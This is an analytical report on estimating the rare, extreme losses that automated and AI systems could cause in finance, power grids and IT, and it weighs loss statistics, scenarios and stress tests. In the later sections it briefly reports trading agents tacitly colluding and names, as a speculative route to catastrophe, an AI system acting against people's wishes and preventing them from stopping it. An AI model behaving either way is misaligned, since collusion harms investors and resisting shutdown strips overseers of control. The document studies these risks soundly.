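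Henderson and colleagues' forecast has the same weakness. They estimate that a cyber incident 100 times as large as the 2023 thefts through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, would happen once in 206 years on average. They put its cost at about $200 billion and conclude that insurers could cope. But the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. They refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data and averaged the waiting times, and a few extremely long ones probably raised that average. Applying their best-fitting α of 0.74 to their estimate that a MOVEit-sized incident happens every 4.2 years gives about 130 years. They used the power law because they wanted a worst case, although the lognormal curve fitted slightly, but not significantly, better. They also measured victims rather than losses, so the $200 billion depends on a further assumption about how to convert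 victims to dollars.

The shape of share price tails is also disputed, despite the better data. Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021), in *Financial Return Distributions*, conclude that an α of 3 is a useful reference but not a universal law, because many assets have a different α or no power law at all. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives an α of 2.52 for S&P 500 returns but treats it only as evidence of a heavy tail. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* suggests that the true power law may begin only with events expected once a century or less often. In that case, the value of α would hardly matter to a risk manager.

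### Whether the largest events follow the same curve

All these extrapolations assume that a huge accident is a larger version of a small one. Didier Sornette, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that some are not. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) calls events "dragon-kings" if they are larger than the power law for the rest of the data would predict. Sornette proposes that they are caused by an additional mechanism, such as positive feedback, that operates only in the largest events. If this is right, a power law fitted to ordinary losses understates the danger. Dragon-kings might also give some warning, because the feedback may be detectable before the worst of the event.

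The feedback loop described earlier makes the idea plausible. As g, the size of each price fall relative to the one before, approaches 1, a shock that usually fades can grow many times larger.

Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, studied the futures of 20 stock indices between 2005 and 2011 to test whether each index's largest falls fitted the power law that described its other falls. They measured each fall from peak to trough, ignoring small reversals, and compared it with the market's recent volatility. They tested rises in the same way. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 stood out in all three US contracts, where the fall was 133 to 165 times the usual 30-second price change.

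The statistical evidence for outliers among market falls and rises is limited. Filimonov and Sornette counted an event as an outlier if it had less than a 10% chance of fitting the power law. Across 40 sets of falls and rises, that standard would produce about four false alarms. They found outliers in ten sets, but these all came from four days, and the three US contracts fell together because traders link their prices. When they pooled all the markets, they found up to 400 outliers with one version of the test and none with a stricter version. They attribute the contradiction to weaknesses in the tests.

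*Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) proposes a different test for whether crashes and disasters depart from a power law. In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon see clear evidence of such departures in many systems, but they call the field delicate because the data are so scarce. For the flash crash, the trading records are better evidence of feedback than the outlier tests. They show programs reselling to each other as buyers disappeared, and this evidence doesn't depend on how the crash compares with other falls.

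### Short, incomplete and outdated records

A record with no accidents can still be consistent with a substantial accident rate. If accidents arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in 15 years is e^(−15λ), which is 5% when λ is 0.2. So 15 years without an accident rule out only rates above about 0.2 a year, or one every five years, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of years.

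A company would need 300 accident-free years to show by this method that an accident happens less than once a century. Watching 100 servers for three years provides 300 years of evidence about faults that strike servers independently, such as broken disks, but only three years of evidence about a bad setting that would disable all 100 at once.

Leaving out small losses also makes tails look heavier than they are. If a database contains 100 losses above $1 million and ten of them are above $10 million, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, so α appears to be 1. But if companies did not report another 100 losses between $1 million and $10 million, the true ratio is 20 to 1 and α is 1.3. Public databases probably miss more small losses than large ones, and they contain hardly any near misses, which cost nothing. These omissions hide early signs of a fault as well.

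Systems also change, so past losses can understate later risk. Li and Peng calculated a 99% value at risk for daily falls in the S&P 500 from data for the 1990s. From 2000 to June 2026, losses should have exceeded it on about 67 days but did so on 123. They exceeded it on 10.7% of days during the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and on half of the days during the crash of 2020. These crisis figures somewhat overstate the method's failure, because Li and Peng measured each crisis from the market's peak to its trough, which guarantees a high share of bad days. Recalculating the value at risk every day reduced the 2008–2009 figure to 4.8%.

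Li and Peng found no significant difference in α between crises and calm periods. After they adjusted for changing volatility, α did vary over the decades, but these changes did not coincide with crises. The main difference in crises was the general size of price movements, so a company could have the right α and still set its limit far too low.

For software, the change can be more abrupt, because a new release can remove every fault behind past losses and introduce one that has never caused a loss. Cyber losses have also shifted over time, with 82% of the total cost of major incidents since 1998 falling in the years up to 2004, according to Henderson and colleagues.

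Physical limits eventually stop any power law, but those limits may be far above any loss seen so far. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) states that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) likewise extends the trend past the largest blackout on record. A month without power, which is Ahmad and Dobson's ceiling, would cost each customer between 54 and nearly 2,900 times as much as the worst event in each company's records. A hard limit in software can set a lower ceiling. If it reliably stops a program after a loss of $10 million, the company no longer needs to know the shape of the curve at $100 million.

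### Srivastava and Sah's formula

Since past losses are such a poor guide, another approach is to break the risk into parts and estimate each one. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. In an invented example, a lender's program decides 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go uncaught, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000.

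The formula usefully has separate terms for a program's error rate and the controls around it. A company can halve its expected loss by halving either term, and Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on reducing errors and too little on controls. But the formula assumes that harm requires a failure. The flash crash of 2010 did great harm even though the programs worked as their owners intended.

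A bigger weakness of the formula is that it lets automation affect only the middle term. In an accident like Knight's, a faster halt would have made the harm much less severe without preventing it. Srivastava and Sah list the delay in a kill switch among the factors that determine whether harm occurs, but much of its effect is on how large the harm becomes. And if α is 1 or less, the average severity has no stable value to put into the formula.

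Their use of Knight's accident contains a plainer mistake. They take a loss of $440 million, assume a 0.9 probability that a failure leads to harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for the probability of failure:

P(F) = 440 ÷ (0.9 × 500) ≈ 0.98

They conclude that failure was nearly certain each time Knight installed software, but only because they use the $440 million Knight lost in one failed installation as the expected loss on the left side of their formula. An expected loss is an average over all installations, including those that went well. If one installation in 1,000 failed, the expected loss under their other assumptions would be $450,000 per installation, and a loss of $440 million could still happen.

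The result also depends on the assumed exposure. If the exposure were $1 billion instead of $500 million, the probability of failure would be 49%. If the exposure stayed at $500 million but the loss were the SEC's figure of over $460 million, the probability would be more than 102%, which is impossible.

Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many similar installations Knight had carried out. If there had been 1,000 with one failure, the 95% range would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Srivastava and Sah present the case as an illustration and acknowledge that a real test would need the number of deployments as well as accidents. They suggest collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. But their estimates that better oversight would have cut Knight's loss by 83%, and better testing by 90%, rely on the 98% figure.

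### What a company can measure instead

A company can rarely measure how often its worst accident will happen, but it can measure much of what determines how large that accident would be. Srivastava and Sah's list of measurable controls includes detection speed, the ability to override the system and kill-switch delay, which all contribute to the time it takes to stop the system.

Reach is often the easiest to establish. Engineers can count how many machines or accounts one person, program or supplier could change without a second approval. They also need to trace dependencies. For example, Railway's customers on Amazon's cloud turned out to depend on Google's cloud too.

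A company needs drills to measure how long it takes to stop a system. It can deliberately introduce a harmless fault and time each part of the response. The slowest results matter more than the average. Suppose 19 tests out of 20 take five minutes and one takes 50 because the only person with access was asleep. The average is about seven minutes, but if an error costs £10,000 a minute, the slowest response leads to a loss of £500,000, compared with £50,000 for the others. Multiplying the slowest time by the system's greatest reach and speed gives a rough upper estimate of the loss, unless a hard limit would stop it sooner.

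Repeated tests also show how reliable a control is. By the rule of three, if a kill switch works 60 times in a row, its chance of failing on any one attempt is probably below 5%. A company can run 60 tests in a few months, but 60 real emergencies might take centuries to occur. But the tests must resemble real emergencies, including heavy load and missing staff, and they cover only the faults that somebody thought to try.

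A test should begin with the fault, not with an order to stop. Knight's staff could probably have passed a test of how quickly they could disconnect the router once told to, but on the morning of the accident nobody gave that order until the staff had spent most of 45 minutes looking for the cause.

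## Judging accidents larger than any on record

No loss record includes a month without card payments, and nobody can rehearse one the way a company can rehearse losing a router or a database. To judge accidents on that scale, analysts break them into steps and estimate each step, assume the worst has happened and work out the cost, ask firms how they would cope, or simulate how traders would act during the accident. Each method relies on a guess, which is worth identifying before trusting the result.

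### Multiplying the steps

Very few reactors have had a meltdown, so nuclear engineers estimate the chance of one by multiplying the chances of the failures that would have to occur in turn. The same method works for automated systems. Suppose payments, telephones and other vital services fail together for weeks only if four steps happen in order. Each chance in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

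| Step | Repairs and fallbacks are independent | Both need the telephone network | The AI system that failed also runs the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fault disables a large provider this year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The fault reaches several vital services | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody can repair it within days | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Manual fallbacks fail too | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
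| Chance of the whole accident in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |

These numbers are invented. The original fault is equally likely in all three columns, but the risk of the whole accident is 25 times higher in the last column than in the first because the later failures are more likely to happen together. Analysts have fair evidence about the first step, since large providers have outages every year. They have almost none about the last two steps, which they would see in full only during such an accident.

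### Lloyd's scenario of an attack on payments

In the best-known cost estimate for a very large technology failure, the London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) put the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system at $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years. That is about 650 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The scenario begins with an attack but then resembles a common-cause failure, because compromised software disables many firms at once. An accident with the same reach would probably cost less, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and resist repairs.

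A scenario by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies assumes that highly sophisticated attackers strike several financial firms at the same time, as CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* reports. According to PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London*, the attackers get in by hiding malicious code in software used to confirm transactions. Businesses then struggle to pay or be paid. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's also includes disruption to supply chains, lower productivity and a drop in consumer confidence.

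The model estimates the resulting loss of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, at three levels of severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports a loss of $2.2 trillion at the mildest level and an average of $3.5 trillion across all three. The United States would account for $1.1 trillion of that average, China for $470 billion and Japan for $200 billion.

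By a rough calculation, a loss of $3.5 trillion depends mostly on the assumption that output stays low long after the attack. The world produced about $105 trillion of goods and services in 2023, so $3.5 trillion is about 12 days' output. If the attack cut output by a tenth for a month, the loss would be about $0.9 trillion. To lose the other $2.6 trillion, output would also have to stay about 0.5% below its normal path for five years.

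In this illustrative split, which is not Lloyd's own, three-quarters of the loss comes from the slow recovery. Halving the lasting damage would cut the total to about $2.2 trillion, while halving the first month's damage would cut it only to about $3.1 trillion. The total therefore depends more on how far the disruption spreads through the economy and how long it lasts than on how many banks the attackers reach.

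That part also has the least evidence. Some lost sales are only delayed, since someone who cannot buy a washing machine on Monday may buy it the following week, but a supplier that goes bankrupt while waiting for payment does not come back. Past outages at technology companies were too short to show which effect would dominate after a month.

Estimates also depend on what the analyst counts. Henderson and colleagues started from the number of victims and estimated $200 billion for an extreme cyber incident, far less than the estimate from Lloyd's, which counts lost output across the whole economy. Lloyd's calls its scenario "hypothetical but plausible", a much weaker claim than a forecast, and as an insurance market it benefits when customers worry about risks they have not insured.

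### The Bank of England's stress tests

A stress test assesses whether firms could keep working through a severe event, without estimating its cost. The regulator describes the event, and firms explain what they would do and how long it would take. The Bank of England runs such tests for technology failures, currently under the name Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Its 2022 cyber test dealt with corrupted data in retail payments. Corrupted data is harder to handle than an outage because a bank that reopens quickly may pay out on wrong balances, while one that stays closed leaves customers without money.

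A test with many firms can expose weaknesses that no single firm would notice, such as several banks relying on the same emergency supplier. It cannot measure how likely the event is, and firms have a reason to be optimistic about their own recovery.

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in April 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. A group of firms and authorities had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

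Breeden acknowledged that, although the authorities have powers to oversee outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, the government had not yet designated any company for that oversight. A stress test of banks alone would miss much of the danger if the fault lay with a cloud provider.

### Why several firms might fail at once

Three months later, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) argued that authorities should "place higher likelihood on simultaneous multi-firm disruption". Breeden began from the premise that AI tools have become much better at finding software flaws. Banks and their suppliers are among those using these tools, and are discovering many flaws that they have to fix.

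Fixing software flaws slowly is dangerous because once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. Breeden cites estimates that AI models anyone can download are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so attackers would not have to wait long for strong tools. Fixing flaws quickly is also dangerous because a hurried update can itself cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did.

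Suppose one fix in 10,000 crashes the machines that receive it. A group of firms that shares 1,000 fixes a year can then expect such a crash about once a decade. If AI tools raise the number of fixes to 5,000 a year and the failure rate per fix stays the same, the group can expect a crash about every two years.

The argument is persuasive because attacks and hurried repairs both reach firms through software they share. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise warns of rising cyber threats combined with heavy reliance on a few outside providers. But Breeden doesn't estimate how much the likelihood has risen, and the increase may be temporary. Because software contains a limited number of old flaws, firms may be safer once they have fixed most of them, provided new code doesn't add flaws as quickly as firms fix them.

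Breeden also asked whether important firms need stronger ways to recover. One bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine has arranged since 2022. A firm could also keep a completely separate backup system, or practise rebuilding its core systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. All three would help with the last two steps in the table of invented chances, where a shared weakness does the most damage.

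### Agents that trade and move deposits

Breeden was less worried about AI agents in markets for the moment. Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that "could change quickly". The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed the financial industry more broadly in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people control, 46% used agents that act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

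These percentages count firms, not money, so they might not reveal a large bank with one powerful agent. In November, however, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that agents still played only a limited part in the functions the system depends on most. It warned that wider use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

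Official warnings have sharpened as agents have spread. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

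Hall may not have changed position much. The 2025 statement described how firms were using AI at the time, while the 2026 one describes what agents could do. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) had already discussed how AI could threaten financial stability.

Two trading programs that learn by trial and error may collude without a secret agreement, because each may discover that it earns more when neither undercuts the other. Both then quote worse prices, which costs investors a little on ordinary days. The harm could be greater in a crash if programs that have learned to avoid competing also withdraw their offers at the same time.

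Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a different danger that month. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in cash and can raise another £1 billion an hour by borrowing or selling assets. Its customers want to withdraw £30 billion. The bank can pay them all if they withdraw it evenly over three eight-hour days, but if their agents withdraw it evenly over three hours, the cash runs out after about 67 minutes.

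Even without automated agents, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Deposit insurance discourages such runs by promising customers their money back, up to a limit. It might do less to restrain an agent that moves money simply because another bank pays more interest.

### Project Logos and halts for AI trading

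Central banks are now running their own experiments on whether agents would act together. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), announces a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The BIS, which central banks own, is running the simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will compare the language models with managers that follow fixed rules. Their other aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify a shock, and which interventions change their behaviour.

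The comparison with fixed rules could help settle whether shared models or shared risk rules do more to synchronise selling, the point on which Kohli differs from Ross and colleagues. But BIS has announced only a design and has no findings yet. A simulation also cannot show how much real money agents control or what they own.

Breeden suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. It could stop everybody, as existing halts do, or only AI agents, so that people could continue to trade.

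The selective version has two weaknesses. The first is that exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter lists this among the things financial firms still need to establish, along with whom an agent represents and what it is allowed to do. An order that an agent proposes and a customer approves would be hard to classify. The second is that stopping the agents could remove most of the buyers, if agents had become the main source of liquidity.

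Suspending a single faulty model would do less damage than halting the whole market, since agents on other models could still buy, but brokers would have to record which model was behind each order. For other crashes, an ordinary halt already works without anyone knowing who is selling, and in Wang and Saxena's simulations such a freeze contained all three shocks. At present, the case for extending ordinary halts to markets that lack them, such as many crypto exchanges, is stronger than the case for inventing a halt that applies only to AI.

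### The argument from accidents to catastrophe

Some researchers see past accidents as small versions of much worse ones. They expect events to move too fast for people to oversee. They also expect more of the systems people depend on to become automated, and the old ways of coping without those systems to disappear.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI financial crises* (2024) that AI could make a financial crisis that once took days or weeks unfold in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to hold on or to sell and withdraw its money from others. If it expects the others to run, it does best by running first, and AI systems could reach that conclusion almost simultaneously. If the systems instead expect each other to hold on, they may buy, and the shock fades sooner than it would with people in charge. AI could therefore prevent many small crises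 but make the remaining ones more severe.

As people depend more on automated systems, they tend to lose their fallbacks. A company that automates a task can save money in an ordinary year by letting go of the people who used to do it by hand. Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve every action that agents take. As agents take over more work, fewer people will know how to do it without them.

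In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt explains why companies may not correct this by themselves. Companies that build AI systems do not pay for harm spread across society, so they have little incentive to prevent it. The CrowdStrike outage fits this reasoning, since the company's credits to customers covered about 1% of the estimated loss. But Kolt's examples include the manipulation of public information and the weakening of political institutions, which happen more slowly than an outage, so the article is better evidence about incentives than about how an accident would grow.

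The most far-reaching version of the argument does not require an accident. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), from the research group AI Impacts, includes the argument that AI could make technology and society change very rapidly. People need time to make considered choices, so if events move fast enough, their choices will hardly affect what happens, and a future that people do not choose is likely to be bad for them. The paper also notes the objection that AI could help people decide faster.

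The accidents support part of this argument. Nobody could control the Iberian grid in the last 27 seconds before it collapsed. But people had chosen the relay settings in advance, and they have had more than a year since to change them. US exchanges rewrote their rules for halting trading after 1987, 1997 and 2010. The AI Impacts argument requires that people lose control not only during an event, as they did in these cases, but also lose the ability to change the rules between events, and no accident so far has come close to that.

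### Whether the usual limits would still hold

Past losses stayed bounded for several reasons, and automation would weaken some of them more than others.

Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 flash crash because a trade is an entry in a record and a few exchanges controlled the records. They could still do this if AI agents did all the trading, but it would be much harder if the agents also maintained the records and ran the recovery, because one faulty agent could then damage both the accounts and the backups needed to correct them. UniSuper, the Australian pension fund, kept its data because Google had no access to one of its backups, and a backup that an agent had no access to would offer the same protection. Accurate records would not bring back money that a fraudster had already spent, or settle who should pay. The Financial Policy Committee regards liability for agents' transactions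 as an open question.

Outsiders can rescue a firm only if they still have money themselves. Investors put $400 million into Knight Capital within a week of its accident, but insurers could not rescue the world economy in Lloyd's scenario. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at $9.2 billion in 2022 and forecast at most $25 billion by 2025, less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion loss. Governments can borrow far more, but money can't restore lost data or restart a payment network.

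AI agents could leave too little time to arrange that capital, even though it would still exist. Negotiations that take a weekend would be too slow to save a bank that runs out of cash in 67 minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed central bank lending that starts automatically under rules set in advance. This could stop a run on a sound bank, but because no person would check first, it could also lend to an insolvent bank or respond to a false signal.

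Manual fallback is the limit most likely to fail. In Spain and Portugal, staff restarted a dead grid by phone and by hand, and telephone failures slowed them down. If AI agents had run every previous restart, fewer people would have known the procedure. This loss of skill would also be hard to notice until someone needed it. A company can test whether its staff can still recover manually by running a drill with its AI agents switched off.

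Physical limits are more dependable. A faulty program cannot make a power line carry unlimited current, and relays protected nearly all of the Iberian grid's equipment from damage. These limits would still hold under AI control as long as the agents could not change the relays' settings. A fuse or a mechanical stop is safer still, since it has no software to change. But physical limits also slow repairs. In 2024, technicians had to visit crashed computers one by one, and faster diagnosis would not have reduced their travel time.

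Defenders of automation also point out that it speeds up detection and repair. Cloudflare's automated test detected the fault of November 2025 in about three minutes, but engineers spent two hours finding the cause. An AI agent that found the cause in ten minutes could have cut the time taken to stop the fault from three hours to a little over one. This large benefit applies to the many ordinary outages as well as the rare disasters.

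A repair agent helps least when it shares a weakness with the system it is repairing. Suppose a repair agent misdiagnoses one fault in 20. If it uses the same model as the agent that caused the fault, it may misdiagnose this particular fault for the same reason, with a chance that could be closer to one in two. Using a different model would help, though different language models often make the same mistakes. An automatic rollback avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any model's diagnosis.

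### Why a costly outage need not be a deadly one

The death toll of an outage depends on which services fail and for how long, so a large financial loss is not evidence of a route to mass death. Most of the CrowdStrike loss came from interrupted business. The 2003 New York blackout lasted little more than a day but caused about 90 extra deaths, because lifts, cooling and medical equipment run on electricity.

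If those 90 deaths occurred over two days in a city of eight million, a month without power for 300 million people would cause about 50,000 deaths at the same rate. The true rate could be much higher once clean water, fuel and medicines ran out, or lower if people moved and governments brought in supplies. No blackout on that scale has happened, so nobody knows which. Even with a far higher death toll, it would be a terrible disaster from which the world could recover.

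To cause an irreversible global catastrophe, an accident would have to do lasting harm almost everywhere and continue until repair was impossible or nobody was left to attempt it, so a long outage would not be enough. The nearest precedent is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported nuclear missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. If the system had been able to launch missiles by itself, an error like those in earlier accidents could have started a nuclear war.

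The mechanism in the weapons case is credible, but the destructive power comes from the weapons, and the danger exists only where software can use them or rush the people who can. Another proposed way a larger accident could happen is that an AI system acts against people's wishes and prevents them from stopping it. The failures involving Knight's router and Cloudflare's data file were not of this kind, so a longer list of similar outages would add little evidence. That evidence would have to come from studying what AI systems try to do and whether people can still overrule them.

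The table lists grades for five outcomes, based on this evidence. "Established" means that an automated system has already caused such an event or helped to spread it. The grade does not measure how often the event will recur.

| Outcome | Precedent | Mechanism | Missing evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin of one firm | Knight Capital, 2012, which survived only with outside money | Fast errors with no hard limit | How many similar software changes went well | Established, apart from the rescue |
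| Market crash lasting minutes | US shares, 2010; crypto futures, 2025 | Automated selling that triggers more selling | Whether AI agents with real money would sell together | Established for older programs, simulated for AI agents |
| Day-long outage across sectors | CrowdStrike, 2024; the Iberian blackout, 2025 | A shared fault or a cascade, followed by slow repair | Reliable totals for cost and deaths | Established |
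| Prolonged failure of several vital services | None on this scale; parts of the US waited four days for power in 2003 | A shared fault that also disables repairs and fallbacks | Whether power, telephones and payments can restart without each other | Plausible but unproven |
| Irreversible global catastrophe | None; false nuclear alarms are the nearest | Automated use of weapons, or AI that people cannot stop | A demonstrated route from a system's failure to permanent worldwide harm | Speculative, and past outages barely bear on it |
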